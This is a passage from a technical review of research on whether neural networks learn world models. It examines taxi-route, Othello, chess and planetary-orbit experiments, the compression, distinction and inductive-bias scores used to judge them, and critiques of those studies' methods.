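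One of these neurons responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of every answer in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron determines the answer, but their combined effects can. For example, a neuron for the range 150 to 180 and another for results ending in 8 would together narrow the answer to 158, 168 or 178.

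Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to such heuristics, though their criterion was fairly loose, requiring only a 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and those its heuristic covered. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the relevant problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems a model got wrong than to those it got right, but they contributed slightly less in total towards the correct answer.

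The researchers also examined one model at intervals during training. The heuristics built up gradually and already explained most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest stage tested. The researchers found no sign of a late switch to another method, of the kind seen in grokking.

They argue that heuristics can be enough to find legal moves in a board game but are unlikely to work for every sum. Othello has a fixed number of patterns, so a large enough network can cover them all, whereas numbers can always get longer. The Othello rules also fill in a shared board that later layers use, while many of the arithmetic neurons directly raise the scores of particular answers. The closest thing to a board in arithmetic would be the digits of the result and the carries between them.

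At least one model seems to lack part of this. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a small Llama model after further training on arithmetic. Probes could read the last digit of each number being added, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent. Even when the representation improved, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits. That failure is hard to interpret because longer numbers test both whether a model can represent them and whether it can apply the addition procedure.

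Other models may work more systematically. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) concludes that language models solve arithmetic digit by digit, which is closer to the way schools teach it. Much may depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when networks learn addition from scratch and an answer takes several tokens, each token is a sum that wraps around at 1,000, and the networks learn to arrange numbers in circles. When the answer fits in one token, several strategies work, and the training method affects which representation the networks learn. Nikankin and colleagues studied only models that put several digits in one token, and acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might give a different result.

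## Testing behaviour under changed conditions

Probes and interventions need access to a network's activations. A behavioural test needs only the outputs, so researchers can run it on any network, including commercial language models whose weights are secret. But it can show whether a network tracks the state of its environment or a proxy for that state only on inputs where the two lead to different answers, and an ordinary test set may contain hardly any such inputs.

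### Inputs on which state and proxy disagree

The most direct way to get such inputs is to break the correlation between the proxy and the right answer, as with the mismatched birds and the paired walks, but the tester has to guess the proxy in advance.

Testing a network on longer or rarer inputs takes less guesswork, but the cause of a failure is harder to identify, since a long walk differs from a short one in many ways.

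Forced departures are useful for testing networks that generate their own sequences. Without intervention, such a network produces sequences like those it trained on, so it may never reach a situation in which its proxy fails. Suppose every training walk in the corridor starts at position 1 and repeats a patrol of four Rs and four Ls. The number of moves so far then determines the position, so a network could use that number as a proxy and generate walks without errors. If a tester replaces its third move with L, which is legal, the walker is at 2 instead of 4. The network still follows the move count, so it continues with R, L, L, reaches 1, and then tries another L into the wall.

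### Compression and distinction

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues introduced two scores that compare what a network allows after different histories. A network allows a token if it gives that token a probability above a threshold ε, normally 0.01.

Compression concerns histories that end in the same state. The walks "R, R" and "R, R, R, L" both end at 3, so the same continuations are legal after each. A network that allows a continuation after one walk but not the other makes a compression error.

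The window counter makes such an error on the continuation "L, six stays, L". When this follows "R, R", nine moves precede the final L, and the counter counts them all and correctly allows L at position 2. When it follows "R, R, R, L", eleven moves precede the final L. The first R has dropped out of the window, so the count is 1 and the counter wrongly rules L out. For this pair of walks, a continuation needs at least eight moves to expose the fault, because in a shorter one the window still covers every move before the last.

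Because nobody can check every continuation, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the network after one history and checked whether each token's probability stayed above the threshold after the other history. A pair of histories scores 0 if any token fails and 1 otherwise. The compression score is the average over many pairs.

This test is strict. Thirty continuations of 50 tokens contain 1,500 tokens, so if a network were inconsistent on one token in a thousand, at random, only 22% of pairs would pass. Real errors tend to cluster in particular continuations, which makes the score less strict than this calculation suggests.

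Distinction concerns histories that end in different states, which a longer continuation can separate, as "L, L" separates position 3 from position 2. Vafa and colleagues call the set of such continuations the Myhill–Nerode boundary between the two states. Each one is legal from the first state and illegal from the second, and becomes illegal only at its last token. For position 3 against position 2, the boundary contains "L, L", "stay, L, L", "L, stay, L" and infinitely many longer continuations. A network has a boundary of its own, made up of the shortest continuations that it allows after one history and rules out after the other. Two scores compare the boundaries:

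- recall = the share of the true boundary that the network allows after the first history and rules out after the second;
- precision = the share of the network's boundary that is really legal from the first state and illegal from the second.

A compression score means little without a distinction score. A network that allowed all three moves after every walk would have perfect compression because it would treat all histories the same, but its distinction recall would be 0. The window counter can also miss distinctions. The walks "R, then ten stays" and "eleven stays" end at positions 2 and 1, but their last ten moves are identical, so the counter allows the same continuations after both.

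### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A training sequence consists of an origin, a destination, the directions travelled and an end marker. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

For two of their three datasets, the researchers took pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides in early 2014 and computed the shortest route between them. The first dataset used true street lengths and had 2.9 million routes. The second had 31 million routes, computed with 50 sets of randomly lengthened streets to imitate traffic. The third did not use the taxi data and contained 91 million random walks of up to 100 moves. The researchers trained a transformer with 89 million weights on the first dataset and one with 1.5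 billion weights on each of the other two.

On origins and destinations that they had not seen paired in training, the networks produced valid routes 96–99% of the time. Of the first network's routes, 97% were the shortest possible. The standard checks also looked excellent, but the new scores did not:

| Training routes | Next move legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
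|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, and no network was perfect. The random-walk network almost always distinguished different states, but it treated one state as two on half of the compression tests.

The scores of the other two networks are harder to interpret. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, so it would have low distinction recall too. The researchers also generated the test histories from random walks, which are very different from the routes these networks were trained on.

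Detours are better evidence, because they require only that the network's own moves remain legal and lead to the destination. At each step, with a fixed probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network's chosen move with a random legal one. They always left a way to reach the destination within 100 moves. These are the shares of valid routes:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
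|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The drop from 99% to 69% means that nearly every trip with a detour failed. The shortest routes average about 39 moves, so when 1% of moves are detours, only about a third of trips include one. Like the patroller in the corridor, the network rarely failed unless something interfered.

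The random-walk network did far better, and more data can't be the whole reason. Beckmann and colleagues count that the network trained on routes with traffic processed 8.4 billion tokens, including repeats, while the random-walk network of the same size processed 4.7 billion. The kind of route seems to matter more. Random walks include every available street out of each intersection, while shortest routes contain no examples of how to continue after a wrong turn.

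Beckmann and colleagues could also read the exact set of legal moves from the random-walk network's internal representations for 99.4% of intersections, compared with 18% and 22% for the two shortest-route networks. All three networks had a working "compass", an internal signal for the direction of the destination. The shortest-route networks apparently encoded roughly which way to head but had no reliable record of the streets.

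### The reconstructed maps

Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by each network's routes to show what the errors looked like. Each network generated 6,400 routes between random intersections. The algorithm kept the real intersections and followed each route, adding real streets as long as the moves were legal. At an illegal move, it added a nonexistent street, the one that let the route continue legally for longest. Because the algorithm limited the length of streets and the number per intersection, the map could not fit every error.

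Even the random-walk network's map contained streets that crossed over others and streets labelled north-west that ran east. As a control, the researchers randomly changed single directions in correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

The control rules out occasional errors in writing out a route, but a network with a correct map could still be mistaken about where the taxi is and make turns that are legal only at another location. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk network made this kind of mistake. They also found that it made illegal moves on only 8.5% of such trips, although 19% never reached their destination, so many of the failures did not involve nonexistent streets.

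### Championship and synthetic Othello

The contrast between expert and random training data appears in Othello too. Vafa and colleagues tested two of the original Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games:

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 1% detours | Valid games, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
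| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

Without detours, both networks completed every game legally. Good prediction may partly explain even a compression score of zero. Strong players avoid bad moves, so a network that imitates them should assign a legal but bad move a probability near or below 1%. The opening moves may also provide information about who is playing, which would justify predicting different moves from the same board.

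Neither explanation accounts for the detour results, because the championship network's own moves became illegal after the detours. At a detour rate of 1%, at most 45% of 60-move games contain a detour, and the share of valid games fell by 34 percentage points, so roughly three quarters of the games with a detour became invalid. When the replacement was the legal move that the network ranked lowest, only 1% of games were valid at a detour rate of 10%. The amount of data may still explain part of the contrast, since researchers can generate unlimited random games but not unlimited tournament games.

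### The threshold matters

Compression and distinction depend on where the threshold lies. Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi tests, on smaller samples, with other values:

| Threshold ε | Random walks: compression | Random walks: distinction recall | Shortest: compression | Shortest: distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
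| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

A low threshold allows nearly everything, which improves compression but eventually ruins recall. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of the networks coherent, which is true if coherence means a perfect score. But at a threshold of 0.0001, the random-walk network looks much closer to recovering the map than its headline score of 0.50 suggests. The networks' ranking depends less on the threshold than their scores do, since the shortest-route network stays well behind at the first three thresholds.

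The length of the continuations matters as well. With continuations of a single move, the random-walk network's compression was 100%.

### Missing coverage or a proxy?

A network can fail a shift test because it relies on a proxy, or because its training data rarely included situations like those in the test. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the second explanation fits the random-walk network. Its training trips started a median of 9 moves from their destination, compared with 32 for the trips used to reconstruct the map. The taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go in 0.1% of the training-like data and 5.4% of the test. These situations accounted for 57% of the trips that left the map.

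The compression test created the same difficulty. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. For every pair, they could read the correct shared intersection from the network's activations at the end of both routes. The network had represented both routes as ending at the same place, and the errors came later, during the continuations. In another experiment, they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination. Compression was 0.983 when the destination was 1 to 4 moves away and 0.167 when it was 61 to 99 moves away.

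The researchers then added the correct position signal to the network's activations after every move. Compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691, and success with the most awkward detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of its position therefore explains some of the network's failures, but many remain even with the correct signal.

A decent compression score can also be meaningless, because a network can make the same wrong predictions after two different histories. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network for 300,000 steps and tested it along the way. After 200 steps it scored 0.404, although only 1.8% of its trips stayed on the map. Its score had fallen to 0 by step 1,500 and finished at 0.484. Judged by this score alone, the network at step 200 would have looked almost as good as the finished one.

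More training helps with coverage. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. With ordinary next-token training, compression reached 0.65, and 85% of routes were valid when 75% of moves were random detours. Their method adds a small second network that predicts the transformer's next activations from its current ones and the next token. This rewards activations that summarise everything needed for the next update, as a record of the current intersection would. With this method, compression rose to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under detours rose to 95%.

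Their results also give a reason not to rely too heavily on compression. A network trained to predict several tokens ahead had a compression score of only 0.32 but still produced valid routes on 87% of trips with detours, slightly more than with ordinary training. The scores are also hard to reproduce. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on the released networks, the ordinary network scored 0.52 instead of 0.65, and the network with the added prediction task scored 0.56 instead of 0.71. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens at once improves compression on the taxi data, whereas Teoh and colleagues found no gain from it (0.64 against 0.65 with ordinary training).

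### Chess positions outside the training data

Chess networks show how much a test's conclusion can depend on which conditions it changes. In the two studies below, the network receives the whole position as text and doesn't have to work it out from earlier moves, so the tests concern how it applies the rules and chooses moves.

In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained small transformers with 25 million weights on chess positions paired with their best moves. One version learned from 13.3 million puzzle positions, and another from 54,681 positions in games that the chess program Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself. Tang tested both on 300 new puzzles that require a forced checkmate, and compared them with ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion weights that its developers had trained further on chess material.

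| Network | Best move found | Move legal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on puzzles | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| Trained on Stockfish's games | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| Trained on both | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT (base version) | 27.9% | 83.7% |

Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high puzzle scores in earlier work on chess-trained language models. The comparison with ChessGPT supports a narrower claim. A tiny network with no other ability can get a high puzzle score, so a high score doesn't require broad chess knowledge.

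The collapse of the network trained on games is weaker evidence of brittleness. It had less than 1/240 as many training positions, and it trained for so long that it must have processed each one thousands of times. Memorisation would be unsurprising under those conditions, whatever kind of position the data contained. Tang would have needed to train a network on equally few puzzles to separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. The puzzle-trained network was tested only on more puzzles, so we can't tell from its score how well it would handle an ordinary game.

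Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, reached a more favourable verdict with a larger network and far more data. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights on over 500 million positions, labelled with Stockfish's preferred moves. Beforehand they removed every position that can arise only by promoting a pawn, such as one with three white queens or with two bishops of one player on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on those positions and on stranger ones:

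| Test positions | Move legal | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than at the start | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network must have learned a good deal about how pieces move that doesn't depend on familiar positions. A player who only recalled whole boards would have had nothing to recall here. Its choice of moves suffered much more. (The 22.7% exaggerates the loss, because a starting position usually offers many good moves, and the network's choice was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time.)

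The results were similar in full games. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third at standard chess, fifth at Chess960 and last at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Yet 99.4% of its moves were legal in Chess960, and 96.0% in Horde. A rule of thumb for choosing good moves can fail even when a network can still identify legal ones, and a test that records only wins and losses would not reveal this.

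Passing these tests shows only that a network can handle the shifts the researchers tried. On puzzles with the excluded kinds of position, 99.6% of the network's moves were legal, and all four illegal ones moved a pinned piece, exposing the king it shielded. The network would have scored perfectly on a thousand positions without pins. Similarly, detours would have seemed to barely affect the taxi network trained on random walks if Vafa and colleagues had stopped at a 50% detour rate.

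### Language models and changed worlds

Vafa and colleagues also applied their scores to large language models from 2024, using seating puzzles with three people and three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements still possible. Two different lists of statements can lead to the same state, in which case a model should accept the same further statements after either list.

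The models solved fully specified puzzles with 77% to 100% accuracy, but their compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression. According to the paper's text, no model exceeded 40% on compression, but its table lists Qwen 1.5 (110B) at 0.53. Distinction recall ranged from 0.18 to 0.57.

A compression score of 0.21 is less bad than it sounds, because the researchers tried five further statements for each pair of lists and counted the pair as a failure if GPT-4's verdicts differed on any of them. If disagreements were independent, GPT-4 would have given the same verdict after both lists about 73% of the time. That is still poor, given that there are only six possible arrangements and GPT-4 solves the complete puzzle every time.

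Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested whether a model can learn an unfamiliar world by exploring it. An environment-level query is a question whose answer depends on how the whole environment works, such as whether one situation can be reached from another. Their benchmark has 43 small grid worlds. A player first explores a world without any goal, and can reset it at will. The test then asks the player to do one of three things:

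- choose the correct missing part of a picture from six options,
- notice when one of the world's rules changes, or
- bring part of the grid into a required arrangement.

People outperformed all five language models in every world and on every kind of task. The models also often kept applying the rules they had inferred during exploration, even after detecting that the test contradicted them. Differences in exploration may partly explain the gap. Resets and deliberate waiting each made up about an eighth of people's actions, but together less than 7% of any model's. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would. Claude 4 Sonnet did not use the reset at all in 31 of the 43 worlds.

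The "human" score was the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts at each problem, while each model had one attempt. The models were therefore compared with a good human performance rather than a typical one. The models, which also included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

*EnvSimBench* (May 2026) gave seven frontier models the current state of a simulated environment, an action and the program code for that action, and asked them to predict the environment's response and its new state. When the action changed the state, the models predicted the new state correctly only 10–23% of the time. GPT-5.4 predicted the response correctly in 75.7% of these cases but the new state in only 22.7%, so correctly predicting the response is poor evidence that a model has updated the state.

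These scores probably understate what the models can do, because the models answered without extended reasoning. Five of the seven scored between 21% and 23%, despite being very different models. They might share a weakness, but something about the answer format could also have caused them all to fail in the same cases. Since each prompt contained the current state, the benchmark couldn't test whether models treat different histories alike when they lead to the same state.

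*CivWorldBench* (October 2026) comes closer to testing models on shifted worlds. Models forecast how simulated worlds with several competing agents would develop, and tried to identify hidden rules. Across three settings, GPT-5.6 Sol classified the frequency of disasters correctly in 66–73% of cases, but the cost of growth in only 32–44%. Claude Opus 5 scored similarly, at 63–71% and 33–39%.

When the benchmark changed the worlds' rules, Flash-Next forecast quantities better, Gemma 4 forecast them worse, and Opus 5 did about as well as before. The changed worlds also differed in how much of their history the models could use, and the benchmark did not match them to the original worlds for difficulty. Opus 5's score could therefore have stayed steady because the new rules did not make its forecasts worse, or because they did but the changed worlds were easier in other ways.

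## Testing what a network learns next: the dispute over planetary orbits

Most behavioural tests use the task a network was trained on. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues instead tested what a network learns from a few examples of a new task. Suppose some tiles in the corridor are wet, and a network has to learn from labelled walks to predict whether the walker ends on a wet tile. If the network already tracks the walker's position, it should need only a few examples and give the same answer for every walk that ends on the same tile. If it relies on something else, its answers on new walks should show this.

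They applied the test to the corridor, to Othello and to a network that predicts the paths of planets. The planetary result caused the most argument, because the network's forecasts were almost perfect but it seemed to have learned nothing resembling Newton's law of gravitation.

### The inductive bias probe

A few examples never settle what a network should predict for all other inputs, so every learning method has to favour some patterns over others. These preferences are its inductive bias. Simplicity bias is one example. The inductive bias probe, which doesn't read activations as other probes do, measures whether a network's preferences follow the state of its environment:

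1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Take 100 inputs and label each one according to its state.
3. Fine-tune the network on them, which means continuing its training from its existing weights.
4. Record its predictions on other inputs.
5. Return to the original network and repeat with new labels, 100 times in all.

Write φ(x) for the state that input x leads to, and m(x) for the fine-tuned network's prediction. The two scores are

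same-state score = P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

different-state score = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ),

where the probabilities run over pairs of inputs and over all the labellings. They resemble compression and distinction, but they concern what a network learns next and not what it already predicts.

Suppose positions 2, 3 and 5 of the corridor get the label 1, and positions 1 and 4 get 0. The walks "stay, R" and "R, then ten stays" both end at position 2. A position tracker fine-tuned on short walks predicts label 1 for both. The window counter computes position 2 for the first walk and position 1 for the second, so it predicts label 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Random labelling gives positions 1 and 2 different labels half the time, so over many labellings the window counter's same-state score for this pair is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

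Even a perfect learner has a different-state score of only 0.5 by this formula, because two states often get the same label by chance. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect. As with compression and distinction, neither score is enough on its own. A model that always predicts the label 1 gets a same-state score of 1 and a different-state score of 0, while one that predicts by coin toss gets the reverse.

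### Scores in the corridor and in Othello

Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network. In each cell below, the first number is for a network fine-tuned from random weights, and the second is for one that had first trained on next-token prediction:

| Network | Corridor, same-state | Corridor, different-state | Othello, same-state | Othello, different-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346, 0.574 | 0.749, 0.803 | 0.228, 0.632 | 0.990, 0.797 |
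| LSTM | 0.456, 0.782 | 0.718, 0.921 | 0.438, 0.563 | 0.681, 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268, 0.483 | 0.742, 0.677 | 0.708, 0.703 | 0.843, 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260, 0.571 | 0.771, 0.866 | 0.303, 0.682 | 0.929, 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244, 0.617 | 0.785, 0.864 | 0.468, 0.653 | 0.896, 0.694 |

In the corridor, pre-training raised every network's same-state score, but the transformer's reached only 0.483. At that score, it gave the same prediction for two walks ending at the same position about 74% of the time, although its most probable next move was always legal. The other four designs, which carry a running summary from token to token, all did better.

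In Othello, pre-training hardly changed the transformer's same-state score, which went from 0.708 to 0.703. The score before pre-training was unusually high, perhaps because of the test inputs, which were 210 openings that play the same ten moves in different orders and reach the same board, together with their shorter beginnings. A transformer with random weights draws on all earlier moves almost equally, so it processes different orders of the same moves in nearly the same way. An RNN, which processes moves one at a time, scored only 0.228 without pre-training.

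The unchanged score doesn't show that pre-training taught the transformer nothing reusable about the board. Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on three new questions about the board, and the pre-trained transformer did far better than one starting from random weights:

| Question | Random weights | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
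| How do black's discs compare along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

They conclude that networks with better probe scores do better on these new tasks. Their evidence is the correlation between accuracy and the ratio of the same-state score to 1 minus the different-state score, which they report without signs as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for the three questions. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes but negative signs, meaning that networks with a higher ratio did worse on the new tasks. The correlations stay negative when the untrained RNN, which has an extreme ratio, is excluded. The same-state score alone rises with accuracy (correlations of 0.53, 0.59 and 0.77), so this half of the probe may still be informative.

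The different-state score has a more basic problem in Othello. A network that represents the board square by square will tend to give similar predictions for boards that differ by one disc, which is sensible for most questions about a board. The score penalises this similarity because random labels follow no such pattern, while the untrained RNN, whose predictions were close to coin tosses, scored 0.990.

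The scores also depend on how much fine-tuning data the network gets. With 10 Othello examples instead of 100, the pre-trained transformer's same-state score was 0.862 and its other score was 0.363. With 500 examples, the same-state score fell to 0.578 and the other rose to 0.853. Extra examples with correct labels should not have lowered the same-state score if it measured only how well the network tracks the board.

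### Grouping boards by their legal moves

If the networks don't generalise by state, they may instead group together states that have the same legal next moves, as Vafa and colleagues suggest. Next-token training directly rewards only predicting those moves. In the corridor, this grouping would merge positions 2, 3 and 4.

To test this, they split the different-state score by whether the two states in a pair had the same legal moves. A network that grouped states purely by legal moves would score 0 on pairs with the same moves and 1 on pairs with different ones. The pre-trained transformer scored 0.458 and 0.625 in Othello, and 0.626 and 0.710 in the corridor. The other networks showed gaps in the same direction, so the networks do tend to group states by legal moves, but they are far from doing so purely.

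The corridor result has another possible explanation. Positions 2, 3 and 4 average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs with different legal moves average 2.3. A network that stored the position as a number, and gave similar predictions for nearby numbers, would show the same gap without using the legal moves.

In a second, more direct Othello experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained Mamba network to output the whole board. Even when the network got some squares wrong, the board it produced often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

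Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced the origin of this tendency. They trained a transformer on random Othello games and found that they could decode a square's state more accurately with linear probes when the square affected which next moves were legal. The gap appeared at every layer and grew with depth.

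They then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data, and split each weight update into three parts. For a given activation, these were:

- the part that comes from using the activation to predict the next move,
- the part that comes from later predictions, which draw on the activation through attention, and
- the part that bypasses the activation but still affects it, because the network uses the same weights at every move.

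The first part had no detectable effect on how well the network represents squares that don't affect the next move, but the other two helped. A square that is irrelevant now may matter five moves later, and the network already runs the same machinery it will use to track the square then. Rofin and colleagues conclude that networks learn these squares too, but less robustly. This fits the partial grouping in the fine-tuning scores better than the claim that the networks represent only legal moves.

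### A network trained on planetary orbits

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated solar systems with up to ten planets and recorded the coordinates of every body at intervals of a week or six months. Each coordinate ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun. They divided this range into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million such records, or 20 billion tokens.

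The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. One hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose labels were weighted sums of these quantities. They compared its predictions with those of an oracle, a simple model given the true state as input. The network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

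They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which has size

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Given the force at 1% of the points on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, the network predicted the other forces badly, and many of its arrows pointed away from the sun's direction. In another version, they fine-tuned it on force sizes from about 9,000 systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to describe its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples:

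| Sample | Formula for the network's predicted force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of the laws the search found resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance at all. The same search found the correct law every time it was run on the oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, and so relies on piecemeal heuristics.

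The five formulas are weaker evidence for that than they appear. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. A patchwork of local rules could produce five different formulas, but so could any function too irregular for a short formula to fit. If the formulas use solar masses, either the second or the fifth is nearly constant, because the planet's mass, whether it is m₁ or m₂, is at most a thousandth of the sun's. The experiment shows that the network predicts forces poorly, but not that it uses five laws, or any laws, to predict them.

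The oracle also had an advantage because it received each planet's mass directly. The network usually could not work out the mass from the coordinates, since a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this by giving the network two labelled points from every test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose relative masses can be inferred from how both bodies move. This network did no better, and the formula search gave m₁ / exp(r), so missing information about mass can't be the whole explanation.

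A smaller experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each received 450 positions from an orbit, along with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. They mostly did badly, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and these models are too old to show what current ones can do.

*From Observation to Insight* (2026) cites the orbit study as evidence that networks often fail to internalise real mechanisms, even when they predict well. That conclusion requires ruling out the possibility that the network has the information but a few examples aren't enough to get it to use that information.

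### The reply: how the network receives numbers

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure partly on the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with its own random list of numbers, called an embedding, so the embeddings of neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

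The researchers fitted a linear probe to the original network's embeddings, and it predicted each bin's coordinate with an R² of about 0.86. Because the bins span 100 AU, that R² corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the sun. When they plotted a circular orbit using the probe's coordinates, the points formed four fuzzy clouds instead of a circle.

This could explain the bad force arrows. On a circular orbit, the force always points from the planet to the sun and has a constant size, so it equals the planet's position relative to the sun multiplied by a negative constant. Earth's orbit is almost circular, so the network hardly needs a law of gravitation to predict the force on Earth, but it does need Earth's position in a usable form. The researchers gave it at most ten labelled points per planet. If the embeddings of neighbouring bins are nearly unrelated,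 the network can learn little from those points about the rest of the orbit.

However, the network's forecasts were off by far less than 11 AU, so it must have had precise information about position in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store the map nonlinearly. They also probed only the original network's embeddings, and its later layers may contain a better map.

To find out what makes a good map appear, they trained small transformers on sine waves, which are one-dimensional and oscillate much as a planet's coordinates do. With V bins and an amount D of training data, the quality of the map followed

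1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Cutting the number of bins from 1,024 to 128 therefore reduces the unexplained variance about 16-fold, and doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Increasing the embedding size beyond about eight numbers per bin didn't help. But too few bins make the forecasts coarse. If 128 bins had to cover 100 AU, Earth's orbit would be less than three bins wide.

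The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and train it to output numbers. Vafa and colleagues tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that when a network forecasts an orbit step by step, each forecast becomes part of its next input, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Tokens limit this by rounding every forecast to the nearest bin. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the input positions during training, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong positions. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than tokens at every dataset size. Without noise, they could do worse than tokens on large datasets, which is the setting Vafa and colleagues used.

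### Two positions or a hundred

Continuous inputs alone did not make the network represent forces precisely. For that, Liu and colleagues also had to limit its context, the number of past positions it can use. Their reason comes from Newtonian mechanics, where for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

They trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. One set was the gravitational force and its components. The other described the ellipse that the planet follows: half its length, half its width, and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach to the sun and grows as the ellipse becomes more elongated. These are the approximate R² values from the best layer:

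| Context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian, because it appears to compute forces, and the long-context network Keplerian, after the astronomer who discovered that planets move in ellipses. The Keplerian network made more accurate forecasts, probably because a curve fitted through many positions is less affected by small errors in any one of them.

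The high score for force is not very surprising. The first two terms of the equation are a weighted sum of the inputs, which a network can compute easily. The only other term is the acceleration, and a network that sees just two positions can hardly make good forecasts without computing something close to it. Because the short context rules out other solutions, the score doesn't show that a network would use forces rather than ellipses if it could use either, and the results with 100 positions suggest that it wouldn't.

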